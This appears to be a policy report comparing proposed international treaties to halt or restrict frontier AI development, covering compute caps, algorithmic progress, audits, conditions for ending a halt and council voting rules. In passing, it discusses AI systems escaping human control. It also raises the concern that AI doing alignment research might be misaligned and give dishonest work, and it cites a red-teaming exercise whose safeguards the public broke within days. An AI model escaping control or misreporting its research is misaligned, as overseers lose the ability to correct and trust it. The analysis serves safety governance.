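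*Data-Centric AI Governance* criticizes the whole approach of setting compute limits under the heading “A misplaced focus on FLOPs”. It argues that models already good enough for harmful uses fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that more efficient designs can break the link between computation and ability. It gives figures of 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Claude 2 (2023) and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama-3-70B (2024). The first criticism applies less to the MIRI draft, because both models would have exceeded its cap of 10²⁴. The second applies to every text with a fixed compute limit.

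The same paper criticizes most well-known commercial developers for not publishing how much computation they used. This makes it hard for outsiders to apply a threshold today. The MIRI draft would require developers to submit an estimate in advance, and inspectors would compare it with what the chips were doing.

The drafts still use computation largely because the alternatives are worse. Other measures could supplement FLOP, but Scholefield and colleagues found difficulties with each. The number of parameters in a model tends to rise with training compute and is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure data quality, and a model's architecture is difficult to express as a number. PauseAI, a campaign group, would include any model that its developers expect to surpass GPT-4, but admits this might be hard to enforce.

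LawAI, a legal research institute, responds to the criticism that any particular number is arbitrary by saying that the same is true of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66. Governments set such limits anyway because a rule has to draw the line somewhere. This is a fair defence of having thresholds, but road engineers can use decades of accident data to choose a speed, while the drafters have no such record for training runs.

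### What sixteen chips can do

Under the MIRI draft, a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, which its owner must keep in a declared and monitored facility. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so the rule doesn't cover two servers in one building, but adding a third brings all three under it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many.

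Scher and colleagues chose 16 by estimating how long a forbidden training run would take on the largest cluster that inspectors never see. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second when training in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, so sixteen can perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the team assumes that they reach 50% of this speed, which it considers realistic but optimistic. That leaves 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second.

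At this rate the cluster takes 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where a developer needs approval, and 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the outright ban begins. A group with 16 chips could easily exceed the lower threshold in secret, and the team accepts this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. To exceed the upper threshold, the group would have to run the same chips for two years, longer than any known training run, and someone might notice.

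The limit on post-training gives much less protection, because it is set at 10²³ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in 73 days. That cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but ten hidden clusters of 16 chips, working together over a network, could in principle do it in 73 days. The draft would treat them as one covered cluster once they shared a task, but inspectors would have to find them first. Splitting the work across sites also slows it down, and Article VIII restricts research into better ways of splitting it.

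A lower hardware limit would lengthen these times. MIRI's team mentions eight chips as a possibility but hesitates because small clusters are so hard to find. It concedes that even a cluster of 16 chips “probably isn't reliably monitorable”. Hobbyists might cross a lower training limit by accident, which should not happen at 10²² FLOP. The CTB could also test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether algorithms were improving despite the halt.

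One reader of MIRI's note thought 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for a superintelligence. The reader argued that no inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on such a limit. The draft's only defence against this case is its restrictions on research.

### How fast better algorithms erode a cap

As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, which none of these figures accounts for. Scher and colleagues, following Ho and colleagues (2024), assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP by today's methods after one year, and one of 9 × 10²² FLOP after two. Matching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require a hundredfold improvement, which would take about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100).

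By then, a model as capable as one the draft now bans outright would no longer need anyone's approval. A group with 16 H100s could train it in a week instead of two years. The hardware limit would become ineffective sooner. After one year, five H100s could do the same work as fast as 16 can today, and after two and a half years, a single H100 could. A top gaming PC, which has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, could do so one or two years after that.

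The cap of 10²⁴ has already loosened in this way. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took four times that much computing power to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they make up that difference in about 15 months, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could probably have trained an equally capable model within the limit. The version of the agreement in the IASEAI proceedings of July 2026 keeps the original number, though Scher and colleagues say there that models trained at the threshold will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

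The time a hundredfold improvement would take depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is uncertain. MIRI's note says that more recent data show a trend that “appears to be much faster”, but gives no figure. At five times a year, the improvement would take less than three years, and at ten times a year it would take two. Aguirre cites a slower rate from image recognition, 2.5 times a year, at which it would take five years. Averages may also mislead, because progress comes partly in jumps, such as the 7.2-fold reduction that Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer.

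These calculations assume that research continues as before, which the ban on research is meant to prevent. The ban would have to be very effective, because *A Narrow Path* aims to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. For a run of 10²² FLOP to stay below the level of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run for that long, algorithms could improve by no more than about 26% a year. If the ban cut the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, which would be a considerable achievement, the margin would last a little over 11 years.

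*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues, as its main objection to regulating by compute, that a threshold would help for a few years at most, because training costs will keep falling until more people can afford to train a dangerous model than anyone could police. MIRI's own figures roughly support this for a threshold used alone. The drafters respond by restricting research and lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty has its parties review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year and recognises that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, each annual review would have to cut the threshold by two thirds to keep its effect the same. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise thresholds every couple of months.

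Each time the cap is lowered, it restricts more ordinary computing. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre cites a study in which the price of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. If that continued, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years, which many small firms could afford. He accepts that limits on computation may eventually become irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate AI by its risks or abilities instead.

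### Models that already exist

A cap on training does not affect existing models, and the MIRI draft limits only changes to them. It counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, which needs approval above 10²² FLOP and is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Governments cannot recall published weights, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications.

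The limit of 10²³ FLOP is one fortieth of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, so it rules out training such a model from scratch. It may still allow dangerous improvements to an existing model. The notes on Article IV do not estimate how much ability a developer could add within the limit, and that amount would change as post-training methods improve.

A developer can also improve a model's results without further training. In inference scaling, which OpenAI's o-series made prominent, a model uses more computation on each question, for example by working through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The weights stay the same, so this computation doesn't count towards the limit in either the MIRI draft or the Moratorium Threshold. Scher and colleagues list inference scaling as an early sign that their plan may rely too heavily on the current way of building AI, but they thought the agreement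 would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon.

Aguirre's plan restricts the computation used to run a model. His cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to all the computation that goes into an output, including the computation spent on producing it, and his speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second applies while the model runs. If several models pass work to one another, their computation counts together. But a system could use about 100,000 H100s before reaching the speed limit, so the limit would leave most of today's uses of AI untouched, including a company's use of AI to do research.

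The MIRI draft is most out of date on this last use. The team built the agreement around training because it assumed, in August 2025, that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence. It also stated that this assumption would fail once developers had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development, because such a system could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware.

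By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. This does not prove that the condition has been met, because people there still choose many of the research questions and judge the results, but it does make the 2025 assumption unsafe. The arithmetic on the previous pages also depends on that assumption, since models that help discover better algorithms would shorten the 4.2 years. Yet the July 2026 version still describes the proposal as technically sufficient “if implemented today”, with the same thresholds as before.

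If the agreement took effect in 2027, the companies would keep every model they had trained by then, and nobody else could legally train models to match them. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warns that licences would concentrate the industry, and a low cap that exempts old models could concentrate it even more. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty avoids this by banning old models too, but that would shut down most of the leading AI services at once. ControlAI's rule against AI that improves other AI would also apply to old models, but inspectors could not enforce it by counting operations.

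## When the halt begins and when it may end

The MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and the 2023 Prohibition Treaty would restrict AI development from the day they took effect, even if nobody had yet found a dangerous model. The Conditional Treaty would let companies keep building larger models under inspection, and would stop them only after a government institute judged the risk unacceptable. Supporters of the two designs disagree mainly about whether governments would get a clear warning early enough to act on it.

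### Restrictions that apply at once

The 2023 Prohibition Treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, and its compute cap would then bind those two states. The MIRI draft gives its parties 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, but its Article IV allows no transition period for training and makes no exception for runs already under way. In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, countries would immediately pass national laws and create national institutions to block superintelligence. International bodies would follow in Phase 1.

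The argument for starting at once is that it is hard to predict what an AI system will be able to do, a point *A Narrow Path* emphasises as much as Scher and colleagues do. Governments can later raise a limit that proves too low, but they may not be able to undo the result of one that is too high.

Delay would also make a halt harder to verify. More AI chips would reach more places, and Scher and colleagues fear that governments will build secret facilities once they understand the stakes. In 2025 the team thought large ones probably did not exist yet. These risks are a good reason to start tracking chips early, but the date for stopping training is a separate question, since states could count their chips now and halt later. The Conditional Treaty also provides for monitoring chip sales and data centres.

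Two of the drafts that would begin the halt immediately also provide for responses to new evidence of danger. Under the MIRI draft, if monitoring reveals “worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors”, the CTB may pause a permitted training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers it safe to continue. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty requires each state to prepare and test emergency plans for stopping a forbidden run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. In both drafts, these provisions supplement a fixed cap, whereas the Conditional Treaty relies only on findings of danger.

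### How the conditional pause would work

Once the AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, the developer of any general-purpose model above it would have to submit to audits of the model, its information security and its management.

The model audit consists of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes or other public bodies to carry out some of these tests with “grey or white box access”. An auditor with black-box access can only use a model as a customer would, while one with full white-box access can also examine its weights and internal computations, and train it further to see what it might become able to do. The tests would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve, so an institute could object before the model was finished.

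Accredited private firms could do the other two audits. A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the weights, code or training data, since a thief could strip out a model's safety filters. A governance audit examines how the company assesses and reduces risks, and whether it has a “safety culture”, the nuclear industry's term for an organisation's staff treating safety as the overriding priority. IAEA teams assess safety culture by visiting plants, reading documents and interviewing employees.

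The institutes then decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, but the paper gives them two standards. One sentence says they "should be convinced" that the risk is not unacceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next calls for a pause if they "determine" that it is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Tests will often be inconclusive, and the paper does not say whether development may continue in that case.

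Experts whom Scholefield and colleagues review also disagree about whether officials should have to prove danger or developers should have to prove safety. Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove danger, so he wants tests that would persuade a sceptical public, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide “affirmative evidence of safety”, as companies do in other high-risk industries, although they admit that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. The Conditional Treaty lets the institutes demand a safety case but does not oblige them to.

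It is also unclear how much would have to stop. In the *Time* essay, states promise to halt “any potentially unsafe training within their borders” once AI comes too close to escaping control. In the paper, states pause the development of the model that failed. If one American company's model failed, the essay's rule could stop its competitors too, while the paper's rule would let them continue until their own models failed. Barten's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, opens by describing a proposal to “pause AI” but then lists provisions that pause a single model. The recommendations do not specify who could end a pause or what evidence would be enough.

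The authors suggest a risk threshold for AI only in the essay. A company could go on developing more general AI if it showed that its model's risk of loss of control was below, “say, 0.002% per year”. That is one chance in 50,000, which the essay describes as the accepted safety threshold for nuclear reactors. A footnote in the paper cites a US goal for reactors of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage, which is five times as high.

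Both comparisons with reactors are loose. Damage to a reactor core may harm nobody outside the plant, whereas the essay is about human extinction. The essay's limit also applies to each model separately. If 50 models each had the maximum allowed risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade.

Measuring such a small risk would be harder still. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control. A regulator who took the figure literally might never be able to approve an advanced model, and the Conditional Treaty would then work much like a ban.

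### Whether to wait for a finding

The best argument for making a halt conditional is that states might promise to halt after a finding of danger even if they would refuse to halt now. A government that halts today gives up products and perhaps a technological lead to prevent a harm that its advisers may consider remote. A sceptical government gives up little by promising to halt after a finding, because it expects the finding never to come. A worried government gets a commitment it could not otherwise have obtained. The two can therefore sign the same treaty without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If the danger never appears, the world will have paid for some audits without giving up any useful AI.

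*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this kind of preparation “building the brakes”. Society would now create the means to restrain AI, and would use them if the evidence of danger grew stronger. The essay also argues that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably restrain development a good deal as it approached the most powerful systems.

The *Time* essay explains why states should sign early even if they hope never to pause. Another breakthrough like the transformer might allow a company to reach human-level AI within a few months of training, which would leave no time to negotiate. But if abilities can jump that quickly, it is also risky to rely on a later finding to start the halt, because a model might pass one audit and become dangerous before the next.

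Evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, and critics of the condition also doubt that they would detect the danger. Scholefield and colleagues respond by combining several kinds of evidence and allowing for better methods later, possibly including mathematical proofs. The extra audits would catch careless companies, but even a company with excellent security and a sincere concern for safety may not know what its model can do.

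One reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) objected that it left the crucial details for the institutes to work out. Barten, who had posted the essay online, replied that it was meant to outline a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, “including the crucial question of when to pause”. States would therefore be signing a promise without knowing what would trigger it.

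A finding may also come too late. The proposal's main safeguard against this is testing during development, which would work well if abilities grew slowly between tests. But a model that fails a test already exists. A pause stops its training but leaves the weights on the company's servers, where someone could steal or run them. MIRI's proposal would avoid this problem by halting development earlier.

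The institutes may not be impartial. The *Time* essay defends the choice on the grounds that they are public bodies, independent of the mostly private AI companies, and that somebody has to make the judgement. But institutes may still favour their own countries, since one that ruled against its country's best model might give a rival the lead. Scholefield and colleagues also report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, so other governments would have to accept results they could not reproduce.

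A conditional treaty would probably be easier to sign, but it protects people only if the tests work. It would work best if AI showed clear warning signs well before it could escape control. In November 2024, the essay stated that "all current AI is far below loss of control level", but the models of late 2026 are much more capable, and no treaty requires the institutes to repeat that assessment.

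### What would end a halt

Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the agreement unlimited duration, and the articles contain no test for lifting its restrictions. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that states might adopt:

- a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, with a record of solving problems over several years
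- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution

World leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment or the concentration of power first. The team leaves the exact details open.

A record of success in alignment would be difficult to interpret. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers would study weaker systems during the halt, so they could not test their methods on those problems. Even after decades of good results, someone would have to judge whether the methods would work on a superintelligence. A consensus among experts would make that judgement more credible, but the methods would still be untested on such a system.

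MIRI plans for a halt that could last decades because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. It accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it prefers an agreement that can last much longer, since leaders could decide later that a shorter halt was enough. Ending the halt early might be difficult under the draft's rules, however, because every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to relax the restrictions.

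Others who fear superintelligence would accept a shorter delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants development to happen over “maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year.” This would slow AI development without halting it for any set period.

A short pause might also be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems might themselves be misaligned, and researchers would then need a way to get honest work out of them. This argument for a short pause has become more serious as AI has taken on more of the research at leading laboratories, but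 people still need a way to check the results. Nobody can verify that a superintelligence will remain under control the way a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof.

*A Narrow Path* sets a 20-year halt as a goal, not an expiry date. If governments carry out Phase 0 correctly, its measures should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for that long. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the controls from failing because of rivalry between states or secret development. In Phase 2, once the situation is stable, scientists would work towards powerful AI that stays under human control.

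This work would include a "metrology of intelligence", or a science of measuring intelligence, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. With better measurement, officials could tell how capable a system was and perhaps predict how capable a planned one would be. A halt under the Conditional Treaty could not begin without much of this knowledge, whereas *A Narrow Path* would use the halt to acquire it.

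Of the 2023 treaty texts and the MIRI draft, only *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* contains a test for lifting restrictions. Under Article VI, an international agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it acquires “compelling evidence” that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty does not define compelling evidence, and states would still have to negotiate the agency that judges it.

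The agency would also research how to control very powerful AI, so it would judge the results of its own work. The treaty does not specify whether it could train models above the cap for this research. Article VI lets the agency lift the compute cap, but no clause would also end Article II's separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence. The preamble sets a further condition, that the necessary national and international governance be in place, which Article VI omits. A negotiator could fix these gaps fairly easily, but as the treaty stands, a state could argue that superintelligence remained illegal even after the agency had found it safe.

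### Planning the end in advance

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines these questions in more detail than any of the drafts. He writes that an agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a state wants to leave before then, and that drafters should make the first more likely. Yet none of the arms-control and environmental agreements he surveys, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave.

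Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a compute cap like MIRI's. States could end the halt in steps by raising the cap. He calls a test for raising the cap a relaxation condition and a test for ending the agreement a termination condition. He also assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's AI infrastructure, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

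To choose a good condition, the parties would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit itself. One government may fear that AI will escape human control, another that it will upset nuclear deterrence, and others that it will put millions of people out of work or help terrorists engineer a pandemic. Evidence that would reassure one of them might not reassure another. A vague statement of purpose could therefore make it easier for states to sign but much harder for them to agree later that the danger had passed.

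Finke rates possible conditions qualitatively on four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, respect for national sovereignty, and successful precedent in earlier treaties. An accurate condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy its wording without making AI safer or opponents of AI try to prolong the halt. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. Finke ranks accuracy first. He ranks sovereignty second because states that cannot change course may break the agreement.

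| Way of relaxing or leaving the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
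| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement that set no condition for ending could still end if all its parties consented. A fixed time limit is easy to apply, but companies that expected the halt to lapse could spend the final years preparing to resume at full speed. The expiry date would also give lobbyists a date to work toward.

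The number of AI incidents is a weak guide to safety. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause more incidents, and a period with few incidents under restrictions would not prove that AI would be safe without them. A global AI project could allocate its resources more cautiously than competing companies do, but any state whose participation was essential could prolong the halt by refusing to join. MIRI's suggested conditions include such a project, so they have the same weakness.

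Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type that Finke rates high for accuracy. A council of experts could judge it by estimating the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the council's estimate as decisive if they weigh the risks differently or are more cautious. The council could instead check whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. These could include proving mathematically that a system obeys safety rules, explaining all of a model's outputs through concepts people can understand, or building a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful answers.

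One of Finke's examples shows that such a test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the first result had been a condition for ending a halt, states might have relaxed their limits, relying on a safeguard that would soon fail.

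Finke recommends a five-year agreement that does not set a final test. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A single state could withdraw earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states committed to research before they agreed on specific cuts, but he would impose limits from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

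This plan accounts for how little anyone knows, and the years under restrictions would show how a halt affects safety research. But developers could still prepare for the end of year five, which is the main defect of any fixed time limit. Finke suggests that AI companies could help by turning the minimum safety requirements they already set for releasing a model into sufficient conditions for lifting a halt.

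Finke also considers restricting dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help. Such a rule might not need a condition for relaxing it, since it would apply only to systems that were actually dangerous. ControlAI similarly lists prohibited abilities. For now, Finke prefers a compute cap, because nobody can yet define ability levels in a way that developers could not evade.

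Finke's plan and the MIRI draft would handle a deadlock in opposite ways. Under the MIRI draft, the restrictions continue until the Executive Council agrees to relax them, so one member can prolong the halt against everyone else's wishes. A government that fears superintelligence above all would choose this rule. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wanted to resume development could refuse an extension. A government that fears a permanent ban would therefore choose his plan. Finke also suggests that the approval of a designated group of states could be enough to move to the next phase, which would make a deadlock less likely.

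## Who decides: councils, agencies and vetoes

A deadlock could also stop the parties from making a halt stricter. Better algorithms make a fixed training limit less effective, so somebody needs the power to lower it. Suppose inspectors found that developers could now train a worrying model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the MIRI draft allows, and wanted to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The texts differ greatly on who could approve the cut and how quickly.

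### Lowering the limit under the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft sets up an Executive Council and the CTB. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget and oversees the CTB. It also appoints the CTB's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term that it can renew once or cut short. The CTB starts with seven divisions, for work such as chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance. The Director-General can create or abolish divisions.

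In the ordinary procedure, the Director-General would propose the new limit and the Council would adopt it only if both members agreed. Otherwise, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Council may delegate some of its powers to the CTB. If it delegated this power, a cut would take effect unless a member vetoed it, so a government could no longer block the cut just by doing nothing.

If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may change the training limits, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, without waiting for the Council. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member again has a veto. The article does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again.

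It is also unclear whether a Council member can veto an emergency order during the thirty days. A separate clause lets each member veto any CTB decision, and Scher and colleagues comment that the agency's rapid decisions “must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member.” On that reading, one government could cancel the new limit on its first day.

However, either government could get much the same result without the Council. Under Article IV, a training run above 10²² FLOP cannot begin until inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing, and either side may withhold approval. If the United States wanted a limit of 10²³ FLOP and China did not, American inspectors could refuse every run above that limit. China might retaliate by refusing American runs, which would make the halt stricter.

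This would not work for runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. Only the Council can permanently lower that threshold, so a government that wants AI to advance could block every cut. Runs below it could then produce increasingly capable models without breaking the agreement.

The draft could avoid the problem by lowering the threshold every year unless both members agreed to keep it. Another solution is the voting rule in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two thirds of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls, provided they include majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds all parties.

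### What changed between the two MIRI versions

The draft published with the book in September 2025 would have created an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three bodies. Every party would have one vote in a Conference that met at least once a year. A Technical Secretariat would do the work that the later version gives to the CTB. An Executive Council of fifteen members, none with a veto, would sit between them. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would have permanent seats, and ten elected seats would be shared among the world's regions.

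The Director-General had the same emergency power in this version. To keep the lower limit beyond thirty days, the Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, by simple majority of those present and voting. If all fifteen members voted, eight could make the cut permanent over American and Chinese objections. The quorum was ten, so six could do it at a poorly attended meeting, and the elected members could form a quorum without any permanent member present. It is hard to imagine the United States or China closing down its largest AI projects because of such a vote.

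| | Book draft, September 2025 | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Body in which all parties vote | Conference of the Parties | None |
| Executive Council | 15 members, 10 of them elected | United States and China; may expand |
| Council decisions | Majority; two thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus, plus each member's veto over the CTB |
| Checking compliance | Mainly the ISIA | The parties, coordinated by the CTB |
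| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report to the ISIA; no reply in 30 days means approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Exceptions for safe uses, such as medicine | Two thirds of the Council | The CTB, unless a Council member vetoes |
| Regular budget | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members only |

The Director-General's term of office and the seven technical divisions stayed the same. The earlier version also invited voluntary contributions for AI safety research, which Article III no longer mentions.

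In its notes to the book draft, MIRI said it had designed the ISIA for a world in which many governments recognised the danger. It acknowledged that a central agency requires more trust, and that states might doubt the agency could stay independent of its most powerful members. It suggested that the United States and China could instead start alone and bring in other countries later, and MIRI adopted this arrangement in November. According to MIRI's May 2026 summary, the Council still governs by unanimous consensus.

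Scher and colleagues favour a small Council because no AI agreement would be viable without these two countries, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve a change. The second reason is only partly convincing. Two governments can meet sooner than fifteen, but the emergency power works equally fast in both versions, and a majority vote in the larger Council can overcome a refusal that would block a decision in a Council of two. The main advantage of the smaller Council is that neither superpower would have to obey a rule it had voted against.

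### The nuclear and chemical weapons councils

Both MIRI versions describe their Executive Council as modelled on “the NPT's Board of Governors,” but that board belongs to the IAEA, which has its own statute. The book draft also attributes to the NPT a rule that reserves seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, but the rule comes from that statute.

The IAEA's Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mostly the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22 for two years. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. In February 2006, the Board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council's permanent members can veto its resolutions, but they could not have vetoed the Board's decision to report Iran.

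The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an Executive Council of 41 members, elected by region for two-year terms. No country has a guaranteed seat, and Russia lost its place in an election in 2023. Decisions of substance need two thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes. Resolutions are therefore easier to pass at the IAEA, where the great powers' seats are also more secure.

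The book draft took its three bodies and their names from the OPCW and its majority voting from the IAEA. Its 24-hour delay before a vote resembles a rule for the OPCW's conference, but the OPCW then requires a two-thirds majority. The two-member Council in the November draft resembles neither organisation, although that draft kept the sentence about the Board of Governors. A closer precedent, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side checked the other's compliance.

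### When the accused state sits on the Council

The Council in the MIRI draft decides by consensus, and Article III does not require a member to step aside in its own case. A member could therefore block any finding or action against itself. For example, if China had evidence that an American laboratory was secretly training a forbidden model, the United States could block approval of a challenge inspection.

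A Council member might also be able to protect a run that inspectors had already approved. The CTB can pause a run that shows worrying abilities, but Article III gives each Council member a veto over CTB decisions, including this one. Read literally, the draft lets China stop an American run from starting but lets the United States veto an order to pause it. This may be unintended, and a sentence exempting pause orders from the veto would fix it.

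The draft's main safeguard is that the United States and China would monitor each other. Each would verify compliance through its own intelligence services, including satellites, as well as through the CTB. Either could conclude on its own evidence that the other was cheating, even if a veto blocked the Council from acting.

But if the two governments disagree about the evidence, no neutral majority can decide between them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, one of the drafters' precedents, had this weakness. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and the argument continued until the United States left the treaty in 2019. A secret AI project could finish in much less than five years. Article XI of the MIRI draft provides a dispute process meant to prevent the parties from using force unnecessarily, but it cannot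 make either superpower accept the result.

Under the book draft, the Council would report compliance matters to the Conference, where every party would have a vote. An accused permanent member could vote in its own defence but could not veto the outcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about challenge inspections. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part when its Council votes on whether to block one. This rule would leave nobody to vote on a Council of two, but it could work with even three or four members, which is a good reason to enlarge the Council early.

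### States that obey without a vote

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the Council's two members and make rules that every other party would have to follow. The Council may invite selected states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but those states cannot vote. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand, and they leave its membership to negotiation. Article III has no separate procedure for adding a member, so both members would presumably have to agree.

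A French company that wanted to do a training run of 10²³ FLOP, for example, would have to let American and Chinese inspectors into its data centre and make all its code and training data available for review. Either country could reject the run. The CTB would also share information about the run with both governments, whose companies may compete with the French one. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they could still learn useful ideas and remember them. An American company would face the same procedure, except that its own government would control one of the two approvals.

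The book draft was more favorable to smaller states. The ISIA would not have shared information about declared runs unless it found a violation, and a party could have appealed to the Director-General or the Council if approval took too long.

Taiwan would be in the most awkward position, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island as its own. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear example. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would subject Taiwan's most important industry to rules that Beijing could veto or refuse to change.

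In return, the parties would get access to computing power. Under Article I, only parties could own potentially dangerous AI chips and chip factories, and only under supervision. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit of joining, and economic sanctions against states that still hold out. Members outside the Council would not have to contribute to the regular budget. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of ControlAI's plan discussed below, suggests other incentives, such as a share of the profits if a member state builds a safe and highly profitable AI.

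The greatest benefit would be protection from superintelligence, but a state would have this whether or not it joined. Signing would give it access to chips, but the coalition itself would be threatening to withhold them. A government might reasonably see this as pressure rather than a bargain. It might still join, especially if it had no large AI industry to give up.

On balance, a Council of two is the more realistic way to begin, because no vote by smaller states could force the United States or China to stop. But it is a weaker basis for a halt that might last decades. Other governments would have to police their own researchers and data centres throughout, and they would have more reason to do it well if they had helped make the rules. The two leading powers could let elected members vote on some decisions at little risk to themselves, such as exceptions for medical AI or the choice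 of Director-General.

### A commission, a network or an agency to be negotiated

The international bodies in Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* include a commission, a joint research body called GUARD and a tribunal. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compares the central agency to the IAEA. It would monitor the world's stock of computing power and make sure each country had a working licensing system. Countries would also monitor one another.

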